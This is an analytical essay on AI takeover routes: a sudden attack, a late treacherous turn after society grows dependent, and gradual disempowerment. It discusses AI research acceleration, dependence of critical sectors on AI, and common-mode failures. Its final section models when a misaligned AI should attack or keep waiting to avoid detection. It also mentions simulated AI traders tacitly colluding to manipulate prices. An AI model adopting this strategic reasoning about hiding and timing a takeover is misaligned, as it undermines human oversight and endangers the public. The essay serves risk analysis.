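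They also disagree about how long control can substitute for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, people can keep control of increasingly capable agents. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level but doubts it would hold against a much more capable system. It compares the problem to espionage, where an agency with excellent computer security must still worry about the loyalty of its staff.

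### What would count against each side

Narayanan named several observations that would change his mind. One is AI that learns, almost entirely in a laboratory, a difficult real-world skill such as driving or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. Another is evidence from inside AI companies that they let AI lead teams, choose suppliers and move significant sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views on much of what he and Cotra had discussed.

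In April 2025, he also said it would be a big shift if, by 2026, a general-purpose assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. Companies now sell assistants that do these things, which by his own test counts against the slow timetable he had in 2025, unless the assistants still make too many mistakes to be worth using. The strongest evidence against the continuity hypothesis would be a disaster caused by AI agents with no smaller incident of the same kind before it.

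Evidence against the takeover view is harder to find, because many people who hold it expect a misaligned AI to behave well while it is weak. But their claims about capability can be tested. A sudden attack would look much less likely if AI companies automated nearly all their research and, several years later, their best systems still needed long practice in real workplaces before they could do unfamiliar jobs. The late turn would look less likely if researchers kept catching weak systems in deception and the remedies they found still worked in much stronger ones. If banks and power companies regularly switched off their AI and managed without it, that would count against both the late turn and gradual disempowerment.

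## Whether AI will surpass humans before it is widely deployed

The same AI with the same goals could carry out either a sudden attack or a late turn. Which one happens depends mainly on whether AI far surpasses people before or after they hand it most of their critical work.

Take an invented example. AI does 5 per cent of the work of running a country's power grid, its share doubles every year, and the grid company cuts its human staff to match. If the AI then stops or turns hostile, the remaining staff have to do all the work:

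workload per person = 1 ÷ (1 − AI's share)

| Years from now | AI's share of the work | Workload per person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 per cent | 1.05 times normal |
| 1 | 10 per cent | 1.11 times |
| 2 | 20 per cent | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 40 per cent | 1.67 times |
| 4 | 80 per cent | 5 times |

After one year, staff could switch the AI off in a crisis and each work about four extra hours a week. A hostile AI would have to break into most of the grid's systems, because it would not yet be running them. After four years, switching the AI off would turn a 40-hour week into 200 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. The AI would already control most of the grid, and many of the engineers who once ran the grid would have left.

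The percentages are heavily simplified. The first 10 per cent might include the one program that everything else relies on, and the doubling has to stop soon after the fourth year.

Capability and adoption also affect each other, because better AI is easier to sell and sales pay for the chips used to improve it. The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026. At that rate, the grid's 5 per cent would become 40 per cent in a year. But revenue is a poor measure of dependence, since a customer may pay for AI and still manage without it. By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when AI progress had sped up.

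### How an intelligence explosion would work

The strongest reason to expect AI capability to grow faster than adoption is the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the most relevant version. A company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data from the outside world. Its AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, which produces a better AI, which finds further improvements. If this continues long enough before it stalls, the company might make ten years of progress in six months without building a new data centre or signing up a new customer.

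Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher but also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the process could speed up or slow down depending on which effect is stronger. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, ten doublings take less than four years, and most of them come in the last eighteen months. If each takes a quarter longer than the one before, ten take about 33 years. AI is doing useful research in both cases, and they look the same during the first year.

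### Chips, experiments and data

However fast researchers work, they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, as the AI workforce in *AI 2027* does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

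In one model, researchers who work nine times as fast with the same chips improve their methods only three times as fast. The model is a rough guess, and clever researchers might learn more from each experiment. But it explains how AI could transform daily work at an AI company while the company's products improve only somewhat faster.

Data could be a harder limit. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers several doubts about this. Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the training data and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge collections of text, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Patel found that the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated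 more of it artificially. AI might learn to do both without being deployed outside the laboratory, so the result may support the sceptics less than it seems to.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to measure, because an AI will game a badly chosen test. Patel replied that good general tests exist, such as measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Such a test might well measure the ability to learn, but it would not give an AI the experience of running a hospital during a strike, which Narayanan thinks AI will have to acquire on the job.

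This dispute matters more than the one about chips for judging which route is more likely. A chip shortage would delay superintelligence, giving people more time to adopt AI. But if AI can surpass people only by learning inside real organisations, people must deploy it widely before it can become superhuman at running things. That would make a sudden attack much less likely, however many chips a company owns.

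### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this feedback has begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

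The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

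Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the assessment's most important finding about a possible intelligence explosion, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks but accepts the conclusion.

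There is some reason to prefer METR's judgement to Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

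A new technique can also speed up progress. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and had been improving two to three times as fast as other models. Their arrival explains METR's result less well, because it came in late 2024, within the period METR used as its baseline.

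Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that the doubling implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. If better methods and more training computation each used to supply half of all progress, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total on their own. Under the square-root model, researchers must then work nine times as fast. Cotra estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten now that the easiest ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

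Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation from these figures leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, going from twice the old pace to four times would require methods to improve seven times as fast as they originally did, and researchers to work 49 times as fast. It is uncertain whether AI can supply that much extra labour, and METR's measurement of a single year isn't enough to tell.

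### What Google DeepMind found

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month before METR's assessment, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end at Google DeepMind. AI had automated parts of the work, but people were still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

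In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding. If new ideas have become harder to find, AI could be a major factor even when progress continues at the old pace, because progress would have slowed without it. His definition also covers a scientist who asks an AI to find a bug, which is much less than having an AI run the research. The laboratory may also have sped up in the weeks between the finding and the remark. He gave no measurement, so the October finding is the better evidence for that date. That finding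 also makes it risky to treat Anthropic's figure as typical of the industry.

### From a finished task to a finished product

Outside the AI companies, programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers, and studies of their output show that much of a productivity gain can be lost before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

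Writing code is only part of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Suppose a release takes 100 days, 30 of them for coding. An AI that codes ten times as fast cuts those 30 days to 3, so the release takes 73 days and the company can finish 37 per cent more releases a year. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 43 per cent.

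Workers also report that AI increases the value of their work less than its speed. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong. In controlled tests by METR (2026), experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with the AI of early 2025. Developers who returned for a later study were about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the uncertainty range included a small slowdown. METR thinks the real benefit may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

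The amount of code a company produces is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold, and METR (2026) showed in a July note that two explanations fit this rise. Coding may have become at least 23 times as fast, but extra code was worth so little that researchers spent the time they saved on other things. Or coding may have sped up much less, and extra code was very valuable.

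These losses give reason to doubt that faster coding speeds up research by the same amount. They are weaker evidence against METR's main finding, because the index scores finished models and so already reflects any time researchers lost. Models could still be less useful in practice than their test scores suggest, and tests are getting worse at revealing this gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research requires are also becoming harder to measure.

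A sudden attack requires AI capability to grow faster than adoption. That is happening if an AI company doubles its pace while its customers release only 30 per cent more software. Small gains in ordinary companies are therefore not reassuring in themselves, though people often cite them as a reason not to fear a sudden attack.

### When forecasters expect AI to surpass experts

Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil all gave forecasts in November 2026, but for different periods and events.

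| Forecaster | Probability | Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About one in three, if companies do not slow down | November 2027 | Companies build superintelligence: AI much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling |
| Kokotajlo | Above 50 per cent | End of 2028 | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert |
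| Erdil | About 20 per cent | End of 2028 | The same |

Christiano's and Kokotajlo's forecasts may be closer than they look. If Christiano's one-in-three chance also held for the second year, the total by November 2028 would be 1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56 per cent. This is only an illustration, because he has not given a two-year figure and his definition is stricter than Kokotajlo's. A takeover would also depend on the AI's goals and on whether people can contain it, so none of these figures is the probability of a takeover.

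Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate greatly once companies have fully automated AI research, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil agrees that this could happen but thinks there is too little evidence for such a strong feedback loop to consider it likely. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Christiano's one-year scenario would occur when AI did 10 per cent of the work on the invented power grid. The handover there would have ended years before Erdil's median date. Someone who shares Erdil's view should therefore worry mostly about the routes that follow a handover, while allowing perhaps a one-in-five chance that AI surpasses every expert before most of society has adjusted.

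Cotra told Wiblin in October 2025 that people who expect slow change cite about 150 years of roughly 2 per cent annual growth in the richest economies. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without raising the rate. People who expect fast change look back further, to about 3000 BC, when growth was perhaps 0.1 per cent a year, and conclude that growth can speed up enormously. Neither record helps much in judging whether AI will surpass humans before it is widely deployed, because growth figures mostly reflect technology that people already use. An intelligence explosion inside one company might not appear in them until it was over.

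Cotra suggested more useful measurements. AI companies could publish their best internal test scores every three months, including those of unreleased models. They could also report what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, because research can go only so fast while people have to approve each step. If that share approached 100 per cent at several companies and their models still improved no faster, the case for an intelligence explosion would be much weaker.

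## How far critical systems depend on AI

Surveys usually count the organisations that use AI, but many of those could stop without much trouble. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI. But the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

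By the fourth year, in contrast, the invented power grid's staff could no longer do the work without AI. To see how close real systems are to that point, we need to know what would happen if their AI stopped working.

### Four degrees of reliance

A water company that uses AI to set the chlorine dose in drinking water could rely on the AI to four different degrees.

| Degree | What the AI does | What happens if the company switches it off |
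|---|---|---|
| 1. AI advises | Suggests a dose, and an operator decides | The operator decides without the suggestion |
| 2. AI acts with human approval | Prepares each change and makes it once an operator agrees | The operator makes the changes by hand |
| 3. AI acts alone, with a working manual fallback | Changes the dose itself | Trained staff take over in time, at some cost |
| 4. AI acts alone, with no fallback | Changes the dose itself | The plant shuts down or the water becomes unsafe |

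The fourth degree alone is full dependence. The third and fourth degrees differ only in whether people can take over in time, so a company can move from one to the other without changing its software. If the company's tanks hold eight hours of safe water and a crew needs three hours to take over, the fallback works. If the company then cuts staff until a crew needs twelve hours, it has become fully dependent.

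Human approval at the second degree can also be a weaker check than it looks. A clerk who approves 600 payments in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, so in practice the AI decides most of them. The bank could still manage without the AI, though more slowly. The scale measures how hard it would be to manage without the AI, so it can understate how much influence the AI has.

Older automation should be counted separately from general-purpose AI, because combining them makes dependence on the newer kind look much greater than it is. Society has depended fully on older automation for decades. Card networks, for example, approve payments in about a second, which no number of clerks could do by hand. But this software follows fixed rules or statistical formulas and does one job, whereas the routes to takeover involve AI that can plan and act in many areas.

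### Finance

The best figures come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey that the central bank carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, another regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Of those 105 firms:

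- 80 per cent had agents that support human decisions
- 22 per cent had agents that need human approval for certain actions
- 46 per cent had agents that act within predefined rules
- 2 per cent had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time

Firms could give more than one answer, and the 2 per cent figure represents about two firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9 per cent expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, which would include loan decisions. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

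So British firms mostly use agents at the first degree, with a good deal of use at the second and third. The 46 per cent figure is the hardest to place, because an agent that acts within fixed rules could be at the third degree or the fourth, depending on whether anyone could still do its job. The firms also reported on themselves, and they have little reason to tell their regulator that they could not cope without a recently bought product.

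General-purpose AI is spreading quickly in this sector. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the large models behind most generative AI, made up 17 per cent of AI uses. Two years later, generative AI made up 56 per cent of reported AI systems. The categories differ slightly and so do the firms that answered, but a rise this large probably reflects a real change. Most of the growth seems to be in office work and programming, since productivity and coding agents are the most common kinds. A bank whose programmers lost their coding agents would release software more slowly, but its cash machines would keep working.

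Other surveys give very different results. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found AI agents at 62 per cent of financial firms, and that 93 per cent of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58 per cent of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2 per cent in the British survey. The gap is so large that the two surveys must define "autonomy" differently. Most firms have autonomous agents if the term covers one that files expense claims without asking, but hardly any do if it covers only agents that decide by themselves what to do with the firm's money. A global survey described in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* falls in between, with over half of firms experimenting with agents and about 21 per cent past the pilot stage.

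### Personal agents and everyday devices

Since September 2026, large numbers of people have been able to give an AI agent access to their own accounts. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on 8 September. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people had set one up, which is under 3 per cent of the two countries' population (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). About a quarter of those who had set up Muse used it every day, most often for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures showing that, in the first weeks, more than 3 million people gave Muse an instruction at least once a week. Many more people have therefore set up an agent than rely on one.

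OpenAI's agents, called Dots, also came out in September, at first only for people paying $100 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 and began offering them in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. They can browse the web, send emails and buy things without waiting for a request. OpenAI tests them on chores such as ordering groceries, booking classes and unsubscribing from mailing lists. There is no public count of their users.

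Agents like Muse act at the second or third degree. If Muse stopped working, its users could easily go back to ordering their own groceries, because they did such chores by hand a few months ago. But an agent can do harm even if its users don't depend on it. Parvez (2026) points out in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that such agents can reach emails, logins and calendars, and that some can read phone notifications. An agent with someone's email password can do damage on the day that person installs it.

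Businesses could also remove the fallback. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. Osmonbekov quotes Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, who expects the market to move away from agents that click through websites as a person would. If enough shops then closed their websites for lack of visitors, the remaining customers would need an agent to buy anything. This is a long way off, since Li expects businesses to adopt the standard unevenly, but people without smartphones already face the same problem when they try to pay for parking.

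A machine can depend fully on its software without society depending on that machine. A robotaxi without a steering wheel can't be driven if its software fails, but its passenger can take another taxi. If all the taxis in the city run on the same software, though, one fault could stop them all.

### Power, water and telecoms

Public data on AI use in these services are much poorer than for banks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites American data showing reported AI use ranging from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. Sector averages like these can't show whether AI runs a grid's control room, advises its operators, or is used only for office work such as writing press releases.

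In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied how general-purpose AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure. They argue that operators are adopting the technology faster than they are developing ways to check it. Their paper is a qualitative synthesis of existing work, so it is more useful for understanding how failures could happen than for estimating how common the technology is.

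In one of its scenarios, a company that runs a high-voltage grid buys an AI assistant from a supplier. The assistant uses manuals, incident reports and notes on the grid's layout to help engineers plan maintenance and diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching operation that looks normal but is unsafe. A tired engineer accepts the recommendation, which puts more strain on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other software then reuses the same false information.

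The AI in this story does harm without getting beyond the first degree. Thapa and colleagues also describe "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval. An engineer might paste an error message from a control system into a public chatbot, much as doctors consult ChatGPT without asking their hospitals. An official survey of companies could easily miss such use.

Ordinary automation has run much of the grid for decades. Protective switches cut off a damaged line in a fraction of a second, far faster than a person could. But people have sometimes been able to take over slower work when automation failed. When attackers took over control computers in Ukraine in December 2015 and cut power to about 225,000 customers, engineers went to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the switches still worked by hand and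 the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

### Armed forces

Armed forces have long given narrow jobs to automatic weapons. The United States Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, which may be only seconds away. No sailor could do this by hand, so a ship that relies on the gun for its last defence is at the fourth degree. But the gun does only one thing, and a navy that lost it would still have its other weapons and its officers.

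Human approval can be a weak safeguard. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a hostile missile, and its crew approved the shot. Both airmen died. British investigators found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The Patriot was formally at the second degree, but its operators had neither the time nor the information to reject its identification of the target.

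Newer AI helps armies sort intelligence and suggest targets, and it steers some drones through the last part of their flight when jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. Governments keep secret how much of this work people could still do themselves, so outsiders cannot judge with confidence how far a modern army depends on AI. This is a serious gap because control of the weapons would be the hardest part of a late turn for people to reverse.

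### Why backups fail together

Backups often make reliance on AI less dangerous than it sounds, but a backup is only useful if it works when the main system doesn't. When many systems fail at once because they share a component, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

Suppose a hospital has two backups for its records system, and each fails 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

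0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 cases

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each backup's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a bad update to an AI model that both use. Shared failures then happen 0.1 per cent of the time, and each backup fails for reasons of its own 0.9 per cent of the time. The chance that both fail becomes:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081, or about once in 925 cases

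The hospital's two backups now fail together about 11 times as often as before, although neither has become less reliable. Nearly all the added risk comes from the shared cause, so a third backup that uses the same model would hardly help. All three would still fail together in about one case in 1,000, compared with one in a million for three independent backups.

These figures are for accidental failures. If one hostile AI ran both backups, it could make them fail together at a time it chose, and the hospital could no longer estimate the risk of losing both by multiplying their failure rates.

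### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest recent example of a common-mode failure came from ordinary software. Many companies protect their computers with a program made by CrowdStrike, an American security firm. On 19 July 2024, the firm sent out a small update that made the program look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20. The program runs deep inside Microsoft Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

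Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. These included many that ran airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Some airlines elsewhere wrote boarding passes by hand, which allowed some of their passengers to travel.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But a computer that kept crashing could not download the correction, so technicians often had to go to each machine and delete the faulty file by hand. It took about ten days to get roughly 99 per cent of the machines working again.

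On the morning of the CrowdStrike outage, an organisation with two computers for the same job had no backup if both ran CrowdStrike's program. The outage also shows that a component's market share is a poor guide to the harm it can do, because the failure of a few essential machines can stop an airline.

### The Flash Crash

Systems that share no supplier can also fail together if they react to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and then mostly recovered. The regulators' investigation focused on a fund manager that was using an automatic program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts were agreements to trade later at a set price, and they tracked the American stock market. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of the price.

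High-speed trading programs at other firms bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the number of trades, so the fund manager's program sold faster. As prices fell, many firms' systems stopped trading, which left some shares with almost no buyers. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, during the day, and shares in a few well-known companies briefly sold for one cent.

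Futures prices stopped falling when an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. Most shares were back near their earlier prices about half an hour after the large sale began, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Researchers still disagree about how much the fund manager's sale mattered. Prosecutors also blamed a London trader who had placed fake orders.

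*Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) uses the 2010 flash crash as a warning about handing control to algorithms, which wiped out a trillion dollars faster than people could oversee them. That is a fair account of the fall, but the recovery suggests that people still had some control. They had already built a safeguard that worked as fast as the trading programs, and they still had the authority to cancel the worst trades.

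Newer trading software might produce similar effects in less obvious ways. 凤凰网's article describes simulations by Wharton School researchers in which AI programs trading with one another gradually came to manipulate prices. They did this without communicating, just by responding to each other's moves. Separate programs that buy and sell on similar signals could also widen price swings. A regulator that checked only whether firms used different suppliers would miss both problems.

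These two events are weak evidence about hostile AI. The faulty software did not hide the cause or interfere with repairs, and the people fixing it could trust their telephones, their other computers and the companies that had made the software. A hostile AI could choose the worst moment, disable the backups first and give the engineers false readings. The ten days after the CrowdStrike update are therefore closer to a lower limit than a forecast for an attack of the same size. However, neither event came close to ending human control, and large outages should not all be treated as small takeovers.

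### A few suppliers beneath many services

British financial firms increasingly get their AI from outside suppliers. The figures for 2024 and earlier come partly from Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, and those for 2026 come from DIGIT.

| Share, in per cent | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58 | 75 | 86 |
| AI systems or uses that come from outside suppliers | 17 | 33 | 39 |
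| The same, among the systems firms consider most important | no figure | 35 | 53 |
| Cloud relationships held by the three largest suppliers | no figure | 73 | 79 |

Different firms answered each time, so small changes may only reflect who responded. The rise from 35 to 53 per cent is harder to explain that way. The firms now rely on outside providers for more than half of the AI that matters most to them.

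The figure for cloud computing (renting computers in someone else's data centre) counts relationships, not the work behind them, so a bank that rents space for its staff newsletter may count the same as one that runs its payments there. Supply of AI models is less concentrated, with the three largest suppliers holding 44 per cent of relationships in 2024, but that figure predates much of the growth in generative AI.

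Even a firm that tries to spread its risk may not know what its suppliers use. Suppose one bank buys fraud-detection software and another buys customer-service software from an unrelated company. If both products are built on the same AI model, a fault in that model affects both banks, and their contracts might not mention the model at all. Thapa and colleagues treat data, models, updates and cloud services as parts of one supply chain, and warn that a compromise anywhere in it can affect organisations that otherwise look independent. According to 凤凰网, only 24 per cent of the British firms said they understood their outside AI systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

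Regulators elsewhere know even less. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, examined how those authorities could monitor AI. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the board found these efforts were at an early stage, and that dependence on outside suppliers was among the hardest risks to monitor because data were so limited. The board also warned that generative AI relies on a few suppliers, according to Investment Executive's *As AI takes off, regulators struggle to keep up*.

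Personal agents are even more concentrated. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched Dots, all of them ran on one model, GPT-6 Astra. A single flaw in that model could have affected every user on the same day. OpenAI has since begun sending different tasks to different models, which Forlini attributes to the cost of computing power. This might also reduce the risk of many agents failing in the same way at once, but probably not by much, since the same company trained all the models, probably with similar methods and data.

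### How people lose the ability to take over

A manual fallback needs people who can still do the work, and skills fade when people stop using them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at four Polish centres. Doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the result as a 6 per cent fall in doctors' rate of detecting tumours after several months of working with AI, but the fall was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

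The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the periods. The doctors also still found most of the growths. But the study suggests that experienced people can get noticeably worse within months, much faster than a company would normally update its emergency plans.

In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand, but they put it into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Automation had left them to do the rarest and most difficult part of the job with hardly any practice.

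People who oversee AI may also stop noticing its mistakes. According to Computer Weekly, the safety report warns that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer even when it is wrong. This affects the first and second degrees on the scale, where a person is supposed to catch the errors.

A company can lose the ability to run a system by hand as experienced staff leave, even if those who stay keep their skills. Suppose a water company automates its plant while it employs 100 operators who have run it by hand. If 8 per cent of those remaining leave each year and their replacements learn only the automated system, about 43 of the original operators will be left after ten years and 19 after twenty. The company could still list manual operation in its emergency plan, but without a drill it would not find out how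 many people the plan needed until the AI was already off.

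## When a misaligned AI would act and whether people would be warned

An AI that wanted power would gain from waiting, because each year of delegation would leave fewer skilled operators and make people less able to resist it. But each year would also give people another chance to discover its plans or replace it with a newer model. Striking early would lead to a sudden attack or a failed one, while waiting could lead to a late turn against people.

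### Attack now or wait

The simplest model of this choice compares two moments. Let p be the AI's chance of success if it attacks, and h the chance that people stop it in the meantime. Waiting one period is better for the AI if:

(1 − h) × p(next) > p(now)

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure p or h. Suppose h is 30 per cent. If waiting would raise the AI's chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent, it should wait, because 0.7 × 20 = 14, which is more than 10. If waiting would raise the chance from 50 to 60 per cent, it should act now, because 0.7 × 60 = 42, which is less than 50.

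Both gains are ten points, but the first doubles the AI's chance of success and the second raises it by only a fifth. A weak AI can easily double a small chance, but an AI with a 70 per cent chance can't improve it enough to justify a 30 per cent risk. The model therefore leads to a treacherous turn.

An AI that looked further ahead would compare several dates for acting. In the table, its chance of success rises as people hand over more work. The last three columns give the chance that it stays undetected until a given year and then wins, for three values of h.

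| Year of attack | Chance of success if it attacks | Overall chance, h = 5 per cent | h = 30 per cent | h = 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 per cent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 per cent | 19 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 per cent | 36 | 20 | 6 |
| 3 | 60 per cent | 51 | 21 | 4 |
| 4 | 70 per cent | 57 | 17 | 2 |

When people rarely catch it, the AI does best to wait all four years. When h is 30 per cent, it does best to attack in year 3, but people stop it before then about two times out of three. When h is 60 per cent, it does best to attack at once, though it fails nine times out of ten. Better detection would therefore lead to earlier and weaker attacks. That would usually make people safer, though a failed attack with a pathogen could still kill a great many.

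Replacing a misaligned AI with a newer model stops it from achieving its goals only if the new model has different goals. In the variant of Greenblatt's scenario where each generation of AI passes its goals to the next, an AI would lose little by being retired, so it could wait to act.

### What the model leaves out

The AI in this model gets nothing from obeying, so it attacks even when its chance of winning is only 10 per cent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that can benefit from obeying. It receives a fixed reward for every period it runs, values later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, and faces a constant risk that people will shut it down. It can seize control once, at some loss to itself, and then run without that risk.

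If the AI discounts the future by 1 per cent per period and faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period, obeying is worth about 50 periods of reward and seizing control is worth 99, minus any losses from the attack. The AI attacks if those losses are below about 49 periods of reward. For a less patient AI that discounts the future by 10 per cent and faces the same shutdown risk, obeying is worth about 9.2 periods and seizing control is worth at most 9, so it would not attack even if it lost nothing by doing so.

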